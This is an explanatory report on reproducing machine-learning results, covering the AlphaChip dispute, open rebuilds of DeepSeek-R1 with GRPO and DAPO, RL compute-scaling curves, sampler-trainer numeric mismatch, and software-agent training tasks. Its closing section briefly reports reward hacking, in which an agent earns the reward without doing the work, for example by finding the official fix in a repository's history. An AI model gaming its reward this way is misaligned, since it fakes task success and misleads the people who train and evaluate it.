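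The best remaining defence of AlphaChip is that the public designs differ from TPU blocks. A policy trained on 20 TPU blocks could be excellent at placing another TPU block but mediocre on an unfamiliar processor. This would reconcile Google's production record with San Diego's results. It would also make the method much less useful to outsiders, who would need a large collection of their own similar designs.

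Two tests could separate the explanations:

| Test | If AlphaChip wins | If AlphaChip loses |
|---|---|---|
| Google runs its complete system on San Diego's public designs | The San Diego copy lacked something important | The method has no general advantage over older ones |
| A neutral team runs well-tuned annealing and commercial placers on the TPU blocks from the *Nature* paper | The original result holds against strong rivals | The original comparison relied on weak rivals |

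Both sides would need to agree beforehand on the time and hardware for each method, run each method several times, and judge the layouts after full routing instead of by proxy cost. Google could run the first test without revealing private designs.

A public contest in 2026 came close to providing a venue. Entrants placed macros on public IBM designs within a fixed running time, and the lowest average proxy cost won, as naveenvenkat describes in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading) and Partcl Macro Placement Challenge*. A good score would show that a method optimises the proxy well, but San Diego's results for MemPool Group show that the proxy can be a poor guide to the finished chip. The second test needs Google's cooperation, because only Google can give a neutral team access to the TPU blocks.

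## Open attempts to rebuild reasoning models

Critics of AlphaChip had Google's code and a checkpoint to work with, but OpenAI released neither for o1, which it announced on September 12, 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits RL for this ability. Its charts show o1's accuracy on AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rising steadily as OpenAI used more computation for RL and as the model used more for each answer. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 problems, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

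OpenAI's announcement names no algorithm, starting checkpoint or training data, and gives no compute figures. OpenAI also chose not to show users the model's raw reasoning, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Other labs therefore knew that language models kept improving as RL was scaled up, but had to work out the method themselves.

### DeepSeek's recipe

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe and the weights of two models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, without any worked solutions to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, in more stages. It fine-tuned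 the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with more RL. R1 scored 79.8 percent, about the same as a later version of o1, which scored 79.2 percent.

DeepSeek trained both models with GRPO, in four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer. A maths answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and test cases decide whether a computer program is correct. R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
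3. The learner compares each reward r with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage, A = (r − average) ÷ standard deviation.
4. The learner makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, up to a clipping limit, ε.

Suppose the group has only four answers and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

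correct answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

With three correct answers, each would get +0.58 and the single wrong one −1.73. A rare success or failure therefore has the strongest effect. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns as little as when all four are wrong.

PPO, the older method that OpenAI used for Dota 2, trains a second network to predict the reward. For language models, this network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO replaces it with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computation.

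### What DeepSeek disclosed and withheld

| Part | What outsiders got | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models distilled from R1 | Nothing important |
| Algorithm | The full formula | Nothing important |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, answer length and number of steps | The clipping limit for R1-Zero |
| Training questions | Counts by subject, and samples | The full set |
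| Training software | A description of its four modules | The code |
| Compute | GPU-hours for the final runs | The cost of earlier experiments |

The teams that tried to rebuild R1 in early 2025 had to work from the January text, which was less detailed than the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to the referees, and the supplementary material gave the training cost for the first time.

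The full training data was never released. The revised preprint says the data for fine-tuning and RL will be released "at xxx", a placeholder that nobody replaced with an address. The *Nature* version offers only samples.

The published figures also leave the size of the dataset unclear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies

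10,400 × 32 ÷ 1.6 = 208,000 questions,

but their list of reasoning data contains fewer than 90,000. The list may describe a different stage of the project. An outsider trying to match the original run would not know which figure to use.

The final runs took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour:

147,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 17 GPU-years.

That is less than a quarter of what Facebook's final Go network took, though on newer chips. The figure excludes preliminary experiments and the base model, which cost roughly $6 million according to Scientific American. Outsiders could avoid most of that expense by starting from a base model someone else had released.

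### How DAPO closed the gap

DeepSeek had also run its RL method on a smaller public model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The trained model scored 47 percent on AIME 2024. This gave other teams a practical target, because they could start from the same weights.

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result with plain GRPO and scored only 30 percent. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that DeepSeek's paper may have left out critical training details, and notes that other groups had similar difficulties. The team then made five successive changes, which raised the score to 50 percent.

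| Change | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | +1 |
| Replace questions that give no learning signal | 50 | +8 |

Two of the changes concern length. A response cut off at the length limit has no final answer, so it normally gets the same low reward as a badly reasoned one, even if its reasoning was sound. The team first left these responses out of the updates. It then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a response with 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

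Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, leaving the lower one alone, to keep the policy exploring. With an ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while the limit effectively doesn't constrain a token already at 0.9. Common choices therefore become more common, rare ones stay rare, and the 16 answers to a question end up nearly identical. The difference between the two limits compounds over rounds of data collection. After ten rounds, a limit of 1.2 per round allows a token's probability to grow roughly sixfold, and a limit of 1.28 roughly twelvefold.

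DAPO's token change corrects an imbalance in GRPO's averaging. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 100-token answer counts 100 times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer. The policy has to learn careful reasoning in long answers, and it also tends to produce gibberish in them. DAPO averages over all the tokens together, so each token counts equally.

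DAPO's last change, dynamic sampling, discards questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. As in the four-answer example, these questions contribute nothing to the update, and the policy gets more questions right every time as it improves. Dynamic sampling requires generating more answers, but the policy needs fewer updates, so the total training time hardly changed.

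The individual gains are less certain than the total. The team added the changes in a fixed order, and a different order could have changed the gain measured for each one. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, so a gain of one or two points could be chance, although the overall rise of 20 points is too large for that.

DeepSeek later reported a clipping limit of 10 for the first RL stage of R1 and warned that a lower value can stop many tokens from contributing to learning, which supports the DAPO team's suspicion about missing details. At that setting, a token's probability can grow elevenfold in a single round, so DeepSeek had almost removed the limit that DAPO's team raised from 0.2 to 0.28. But DeepSeek gave no clipping limit for the Qwen run that DAPO's team was trying to match. Clipping is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, since raising the limit added only two points.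 DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens in the Qwen run, so cut-off answers may also have been less of a problem.

Other teams can also reuse DAPO's dataset. It contains 17,000 maths problems, all with whole-number answers that a program can check reliably. When an original answer was not a whole number, a language model rewrote the question. For example, one problem's answer was 11 − 2√6, so the new version asks for the sum of the three numbers in that expression, which is 19. AIME answers are also whole numbers, so the training data closely resembled the test.

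The DAPO team released its data, code and weights, so others could rerun its work directly. According to DAPO's project page, training used 128 Nvidia H20 GPUs. The documentation for verl, the open-source training library DAPO is built on, lists a reproduction on 128 H800 GPUs that reached 52 percent (verl's *Recipe*). DAPO's code and data were enough to repeat its result, while a capable industrial team working only from DeepSeek's paper had fallen 17 points short.

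### Other open projects

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project by the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, started from the same Qwen2.5-32B model but used a different algorithm, PPO. It reported a similar score, 48.1 percent on AIME 2024, after a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's run.

PPO's λ setting appears to have been important. It controls how much the learner relies on its second network's predictions instead of the reward the answer earned. At λ = 1, the learner uses the full final reward. Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on maths problems at 0.95, the default in most public software, but nearly caught up at 1, the value Open-Reasoner-Zero used. A team that had kept the default could easily have concluded that PPO was unsuitable for reasoning.

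| Run | Training questions | Algorithm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen run | Maths, code and science | GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO's first attempt | Maths | GRPO | 30 |
| DAPO | 17,000 maths problems | Modified GRPO | 50 |
| DAPO rerun with verl | The same | Modified GRPO | 52 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Maths and other reasoning problems | PPO | 48 |

All five runs started from Qwen2.5-32B. They show that outsiders could match DeepSeek's smaller experiment within about two months. None repeated R1-Zero itself, which started from a model 20 times as large and scored 77.9.

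Hugging Face started Open-R1 in January 2025 to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not released, including the data and the training code. The project's best-known result is a set of about 350,000 solutions written by R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them. That model performs about as well as DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. This reproduces the distillation stage well, but it cannot confirm that the RL stage works as described because it depends on the finished R1.

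These projects made the RL stage open but started from other developers' base models. The Allen Institute for AI went further with its Olmo 3 models, releasing the data, code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage, including pre-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Olmo 3 Think 32B as the strongest fully open reasoning model and reports that it comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on a sixth as many tokens. Alibaba has released the weights of the finished Qwen 3 32B but not of its base model, so outsiders can't repeat its RL stage from the same starting point.

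### How much comes from the base model?

GRPO cannot train a policy that always fails, so DeepSeek needed a base model that already solved some problems. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, V3-Base was more accurate on reasoning problems than GPT-4o.

DeepSeek's failures support the same conclusion. In its early attempts, a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model never improved meaningfully on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Guo and colleagues conclude that RL from a base model requires a large model, and they recommend that other researchers use one.

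Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek later succeeded with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba had trained this model specifically for maths, which probably explains the success.

A base model's training data is therefore part of the recipe, and labs rarely disclose it. DeepSeek says that V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematical and programming text, as well as web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not add those answers deliberately. An outsider whose base model was trained on less mathematical text or fewer model-written answers could follow every published RL setting and still get a much weaker result.

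Evidence for this comes from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that should have taught it nothing useful, and measured the change in its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in the group | 27.1 |
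| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting only | 13.8 |

A random reward produced nearly three quarters of the gain from the real one. Random rewards often failed with models from other families, including Meta's Llama 3 and the earlier OLMo 2.

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to a habit of the Qwen model. Before RL, it wrote computer code as part of its reasoning in about 65 percent of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code, and these answers were more often correct. After RL, the share exceeded 90 percent, even with meaningless rewards. They trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which favours tokens that are already probable, as DAPO's team had also noticed. RL then amplifies whatever the model does most often, which raises the score if that behaviour tends to produce correct answers.

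*Reasoning or Memorization?*, a paper from July 2025, tested a less flattering explanation, that Qwen had seen the questions before. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word more than half the time, while Llama 3.1 8B rarely could. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

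Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu raised another objection in 2025. They argued that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, had underestimated how well the models performed before RL. A base model may produce the right answer in a format that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Training that only fixes the format then appears to improve the model's reasoning.

The three explanations are compatible, and each weakens the evidence from any RL method tested only on Qwen2.5 and older maths problems. They don't show that RL on real rewards is ineffective, because memorised questions cannot explain two of its results. DeepSeek's Qwen2-Math-7B run scored 18.1 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6 percent for the instruction-tuned version, and those problems did not exist when Alibaba released the model. R1 solved 75 percent of the AIME 2025 problems.

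DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero both began with Qwen2.5-32B, so their agreement with DeepSeek cannot show how much of the success came from the RL recipe and how much from Alibaba's undisclosed training data. Repeating a recipe on several model families would help separate the two effects. *Olmo 3* would also help, since it includes RL-Zero, a set of models for studying how pre-training data affects RL. All of its data is public, so researchers can search it for a test question, or change the mixture and train again.

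### Scores that are hard to compare

Even the comparison between DAPO's 50 percent and DeepSeek's 47 is rough. The three-point gap amounts to less than one AIME question. DeepSeek averaged over 64 attempts per question and DAPO over 32, with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. The runs are best treated as about equal on this test. DAPO's paper reports no scores for programming or science, where DeepSeek's model also did well.

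OpenAI's o1 announcement lists two AIME 2024 scores for GPT-4o, 12 percent in the main text and 9.3 percent in the appendix. The difference is small next to o1's 74 percent, but it is as large as some of the improvements that later papers present as progress.

Small teams face this problem in a sharper form, because long evaluations use up the same few GPUs as training. Verma describes a comparison based on 36 questions in which the ranking changed when the test grew to 500. This is what the statistics would predict. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is

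√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 36) ≈ 8 points with 36 questions,

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 2 points with 500.

If a team also tests many checkpoints and reports the best one, it is likely to pick a lucky score.

The training reward is also an unreliable measure of progress. In another of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Yu and colleagues also found that the final reward on their training questions often correlated poorly with accuracy on new ones. A team that tracks only the reward can use its whole budget on a run without noticing that accuracy is falling.

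Verma's experience also suggests that DAPO's fixes do not always work in other training runs. Verma was training a model to use a search engine, and it stopped exploring after 30 steps. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit was not enough to fix this, and the run also needed another method, Clip-Cov.

### How far behind are the open recipes?

How far open models trail those from industrial labs depends on what counts as open. R1 caught up with o1 on AIME within about four months, but DeepSeek released its weights and has kept its training data and code private. By March 2025, the projects that released their RL data and code had matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment but still trailed R1 by almost 30 points.

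Models that are open from pre-training onwards took longer. *Olmo 3* came out in late 2025, more than a year after o1, and its closest comparison is Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba had released that April. Qwen 3 32B is a mid-sized model and was never the strongest available, so a model with similar performance is still far behind the leading labs. AIME can no longer measure that gap, because the best models of late 2026 can solve problems much harder than those in high-school competitions.

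## Measuring how reinforcement learning scales with compute

DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero were compared by their scores at the end of training, which cannot show which recipe would win with ten times the compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to find out by fitting a curve to each training run and comparing where the curves level off. The team, from Meta, several universities and the start-up Periodic Labs, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips:

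400,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 46 GPU-years.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about two thirds of what DeepSeek reported for the final runs of R1-Zero and R1 combined, and it used newer chips than DeepSeek did.

### How the study compared recipes

Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. The team held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model answered each of them 16 times. The score is the average share of correct answers.

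The comparisons had three stages:

1. The team started from a recipe close to GRPO, with DAPO's higher clipping limit, and changed one thing at a time. These runs lasted about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some versions became unstable beyond that.
2. It combined the best choices into a recipe named ScaleRL. It then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours.
3. It trained ScaleRL with longer answers, larger batches, a mixture of maths and programming, and a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, or experts.

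### The curve

The paper's equation for the score R_C after C GPU-hours is

R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- R₀ is the starting score, before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B is the efficiency, which sets how steeply the score rises around the midpoint. At four times the midpoint, the model has made 80 percent of its gain if B is 1, and 94 percent if B is 2.

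The equation describes one model on one set of training problems, whereas AdA's main scaling results compared models of different sizes.

The ceiling and the speed need separate numbers. For example, suppose two recipes both start at 0.2 and have B = 1.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Midpoint | 1,000 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours |
| Score at 1,000 GPU-hours | 0.2 + 0.30 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.35 | 0.2 + 0.45 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.29 |
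| Score at 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Score at 16,000 GPU-hours | 0.48 | 0.56 |

A team that has only 1,000 GPU-hours per recipe would probably choose Recipe 1, which is the worse choice for any run of more than 5,000 GPU-hours.

Raising ScaleRL's batch size from 768 to 2,048 lifted the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also raised the compute needed to reach half the total gain from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 10,900. According to the fitted values, the small-batch run had made 97 percent of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run had made only 66 percent. The small-batch run would still be ahead at that point for any starting score below about 0.5, despite its lower ceiling.

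### What raised the ceiling

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 to 0.61 in the early recipe, little change in ScaleRL | Not consistent |
| CISPO, a loss function that limits a token's weight without discarding the token | Well above DAPO's in the early recipe, about equal in ScaleRL | Faster (B of 2.01 against 1.77) |
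| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 to 0.645 | Slower, with a midpoint over four times as high |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 to 0.645 | Slower |
| Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 to 0.710 | Passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Sending new weights to the samplers continuously | About the same or slightly higher | Much faster |
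| How to average the loss, scale the advantages or limit answer length | Little change | Small gains |

Three identical ScaleRL runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise. Reversing any single choice in ScaleRL left the ceiling within that margin. The early recipe was much more sensitive, so whether a choice affects the ceiling or only the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. A larger model, longer answers and larger batches raised ScaleRL's ceiling most clearly, though the last two slowed early progress.

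Khatri and colleagues also report that ScaleRL reached a higher ceiling than recipes based on the work of DeepSeek, DAPO's team, Mistral and MiniMax. But Meta tested its own versions of those recipes. Its version of DAPO left out dynamic sampling, the source of DAPO's largest gain, because dynamic sampling slowed down Meta's software. Meta used a larger batch to compensate. The ranking is good evidence about how the recipes perform in Meta's system, but weaker evidence about how well each could perform at its best.

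### Can early points predict later ones?

The paper addresses the problem in the invented example by fitting the curve to the early part of each run and comparing predicted ceilings instead of current scores. To test this method, the team fitted the curve to part of a run, continued training, and checked whether the new scores followed it. In the stable runs, the scores followed the curve closely.

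The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's fitted values, give the share of the eventual gain that each model had made.

| Run | Fitted up to | Checked up to | Gain made at the end of the fit | Gain made at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, batch of 768 | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, batch of 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
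| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

Each forecast began after the model had made at least 90 percent of its gain. In the longest run, the score had at most 0.03 left to rise, little more than the 0.02 margin of error. The test shows that a team can use the curve to predict where a run will level off once it has begun to do so, but not that it could rank recipes much earlier, when Recipe 2 in the invented example had made only 20 percent of its gain.

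The predicted ceiling still depended on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to part of the longest run. The S-shaped curve, fitted to the same part, predicted 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

When fitting the curve, the team normally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early scores often strayed from it, especially with unstable recipes. Under that rule, a run that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would provide no data to fit. Including the early scores made little difference in the longest ScaleRL run, but a lab testing a new recipe cannot know beforehand that it will be as stable.

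The curve also cannot predict a collapse. The study's version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted the same kind of curve to most of its runs, but had to use the highest observed score as the ceiling for runs that broke down.

### Tests by other teams

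Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) independently ran a test similar to Meta's in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B once on maths alone and once on maths and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Their test was harder than Meta's in one respect because it used public benchmarks instead of problems held back from the training set.

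The S-shaped curve and a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the mixed run levelled off more like the S-shaped curve. Forecasts worked well for maths but were less reliable for programming and planning.

Their estimates of the ceiling show that an unfinished run can reveal little about where performance will level off. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mixed run scored 0.367 at step 200. Its fitted ceiling was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours but 0.380 with compute measured in training steps. For the maths-only run, the fit gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours, so the data barely constrained the fit.

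Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They argue that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without a run long enough to reach it, and they use the simpler rule for their own shorter runs.

Their study also shows what a team can do with small models. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and applied RL on chess puzzles. The largest pre-training budget in their main sweep was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a third of what each model received in AdA's equal-compute comparison. They found that a model's pre-training loss (its error in predicting the next token) predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed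 the same pattern in maths. This extends Meta's result, because the ScaleRL curve holds only for a fixed starting model.

Results from other kinds of training are more favourable to forecasting. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the S-shaped curve to a system that learns to prove theorems. Leaving up to the last 30 percent of the data out of the fit changed the estimated ceiling by only about 1.1 percent. However, this tests a forecast to less than 1.5 times the compute covered by the fit, and the paper treats the ceiling as a supplementary measure because the true ceiling cannot be observed. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used small runs in the game Craftax to predict larger ones. The predictions were accurate, but no single straight line on logarithmic axes described the best use of compute throughout training.

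Another team asked how to divide a fixed budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours and measured compute as the total number of rollouts:

rollouts = problems per update × answers per problem × number of updates.

As the compute budget grew, the best number of answers to sample per problem rose and then levelled off. Sampling fewer answers gave faster gains at first, but those gains levelled off sooner, so a team testing on a small budget could again choose a number that is too low for a large one. In one set of runs that also tried 2,048 answers per problem, 512 remained the best choice.

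Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of answers per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 at a fixed batch size and noted that larger batches might behave differently. The two findings are compatible, and they show that a setting can look unimportant because a study varied it too little.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The large effect of 32-bit arithmetic in the early recipe comes from a mismatch between two programs. In RL for language models, the actors usually run on different software (the sampler) from the learner (the trainer). Both programs load the same weights, so they should give every token the same probability. But they do the calculations in different ways and orders, which produces different rounding errors, so the probabilities differ slightly.

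*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of this mismatch in Qwen3-8B. The sampler began an answer with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the trainer's most likely token after "states" was a colon with line breaks. The two programs agreed almost exactly on most of the other words.

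The mismatch biases learning because the trainer assumes that the rollouts came from its own version of the policy. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.4. The token then turns up 25 percent more often than the trainer assumes, and its rewards count too much. The trainer can correct this by multiplying the token's contribution by

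0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

The exact correction for a whole answer is the product of these ratios over all its tokens. If each ratio in a 10,000-token answer were 0.999, the product would be about 0.00005, and the answer would have almost no effect on training. Other answers can get very large weights, so learning becomes slow and noisy. Many systems therefore correct each token separately. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not account for the text before each token, which also came from the sampler.

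No such correction removes the mismatch itself. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, note that training improves the trainer's version of the policy, while users receive answers from the sampler's version. They instead propose switching from BF16, the usual number format, to FP16. Both use 16 bits, but FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers more precisely. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16. The switch made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

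To measure the effect on learning, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved 20 to 80 percent of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100 percent. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73 percent in one training library and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. With FP16, training reached about 99 percent. Each run used eight A100 GPUs, so many university groups could repeat the test.

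The 2026 diagnostic study removed the mismatch between the sampler and trainer by making both use identical arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters trained this way reached a score of 0.534 on AIME problems. With the ordinary sampler, the score rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. The sampler was the only difference between the two runs, so this is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin training.

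These results also make algorithms harder to compare. Qi and colleagues found that several algorithms that performed very differently in BF16 performed almost the same in FP16. In the Meta study, DAPO's loss function likewise had a much lower ceiling than CISPO's in the early recipe, but about the same ceiling in ScaleRL, which includes the 32-bit fix. Some apparent differences between algorithms may therefore reflect how well they tolerate rounding errors. An outsider could copy an algorithm exactly and still get a lower ceiling because of the underlying software.

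The problem is worse in large mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Rishabh Agarwal, the Meta study's last author, described this in a talk about training at Periodic Labs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, 2026). He reported that one fault in Nvidia's software made the mismatch four times worse for Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The slides call the core algorithm simple and add, "The engineering to make it work reliably at scale is hard."

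Small teams can have the same problem when they compress the sampler's copy of the model to save memory. Verma describes a compression method that changed which experts processed a token in the middle of a rollout, and advises suspecting the sampling software when training curves can no longer be reproduced.

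## Environments and tests for training software agents

The environment for the maths problems in Meta's scaling study needed little more than a question and a reference answer. A model that learns to repair software needs a working computer with the right programs installed for every attempt, and tests to check whether the repair worked. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at labs and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, call creating such tasks a key bottleneck in improving models.

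### One repository task from start to score

A software agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. Its training tasks often come from the public history of open-source projects. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, explain how the SWE-rebench collection produces them from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A pull request that fixed a bug and added tests for it becomes a task as follows:

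1. A language model reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
2. A program builds the project in a container, an isolated space with its own files and software, and runs the new tests on the code from before the fix. At least one test has to fail.
3. The program applies the human fix and runs the tests again. The failing tests now have to pass, and no other test may break.
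4. During training, the agent receives the unfixed code and a description of the bug, but not the tests that will decide its reward. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses its next step. The environments that Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-3* allow up to 200 turns.
5. The agent submits its work, and the tests run. It typically earns 1 if the right tests now pass and 0 if they don't.

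The learner then updates the policy with a method such as GRPO. Most pull requests don't become training tasks. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, or about 5 percent. SWE-smith gets more tasks from each repository by adding bugs to working code, for example by swapping the two branches of an if/else statement.

### The cost of building, running and protecting tasks

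Labs and vendors told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. At those prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million.

Running them is also expensive. Each update of INTELLECT-3, a model from the American start-up Prime Intellect, used

256 tasks × 16 attempts = 4,096 rollouts.

Senghaas and colleagues found that Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, took up to 2.5 seconds to pass on each command when thousands of containers were running. At that delay, an agent would wait more than eight minutes over 200 turns. The team wrote its own system, which starts a new container in under ten seconds and is meant to fit 256 on one machine. When a container crashes, the system leaves that attempt out of training instead of scoring it zero.

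Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. If so, labs spend more on using a task than on buying it, so a bad task wastes more than its price. Mechanize can also use this estimate to argue for expensive tasks.

The people Barber and Denain questioned were most concerned about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the work. For example, an agent might find the official fix in the project's history if the builder forgot to remove later versions of the code. Tests can also have faults that no agent exploits. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on data companies, reports that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of repository tasks, and that an audit of 138 of those tasks found serious problems in 59.4 percent.

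Tasks also have to match the model's ability. Several buyers and sellers wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since GRPO needs some successes to learn from. An outsider could therefore obtain a leading lab's whole task set and find that a weaker model learns little from much of it.

### One team's attempts to reproduce six recipes

*Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* is a public log of one team's attempts to run open recipes for training agents. The team had the most success with *Endless Terminals*, a recipe by Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) that trains agents on routine command-line jobs.

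| Recipe | Model | H100 GPUs | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | Success on held-out tasks rose from about 15.5 to 51 percent | 138 of 2,492 tasks would not build |
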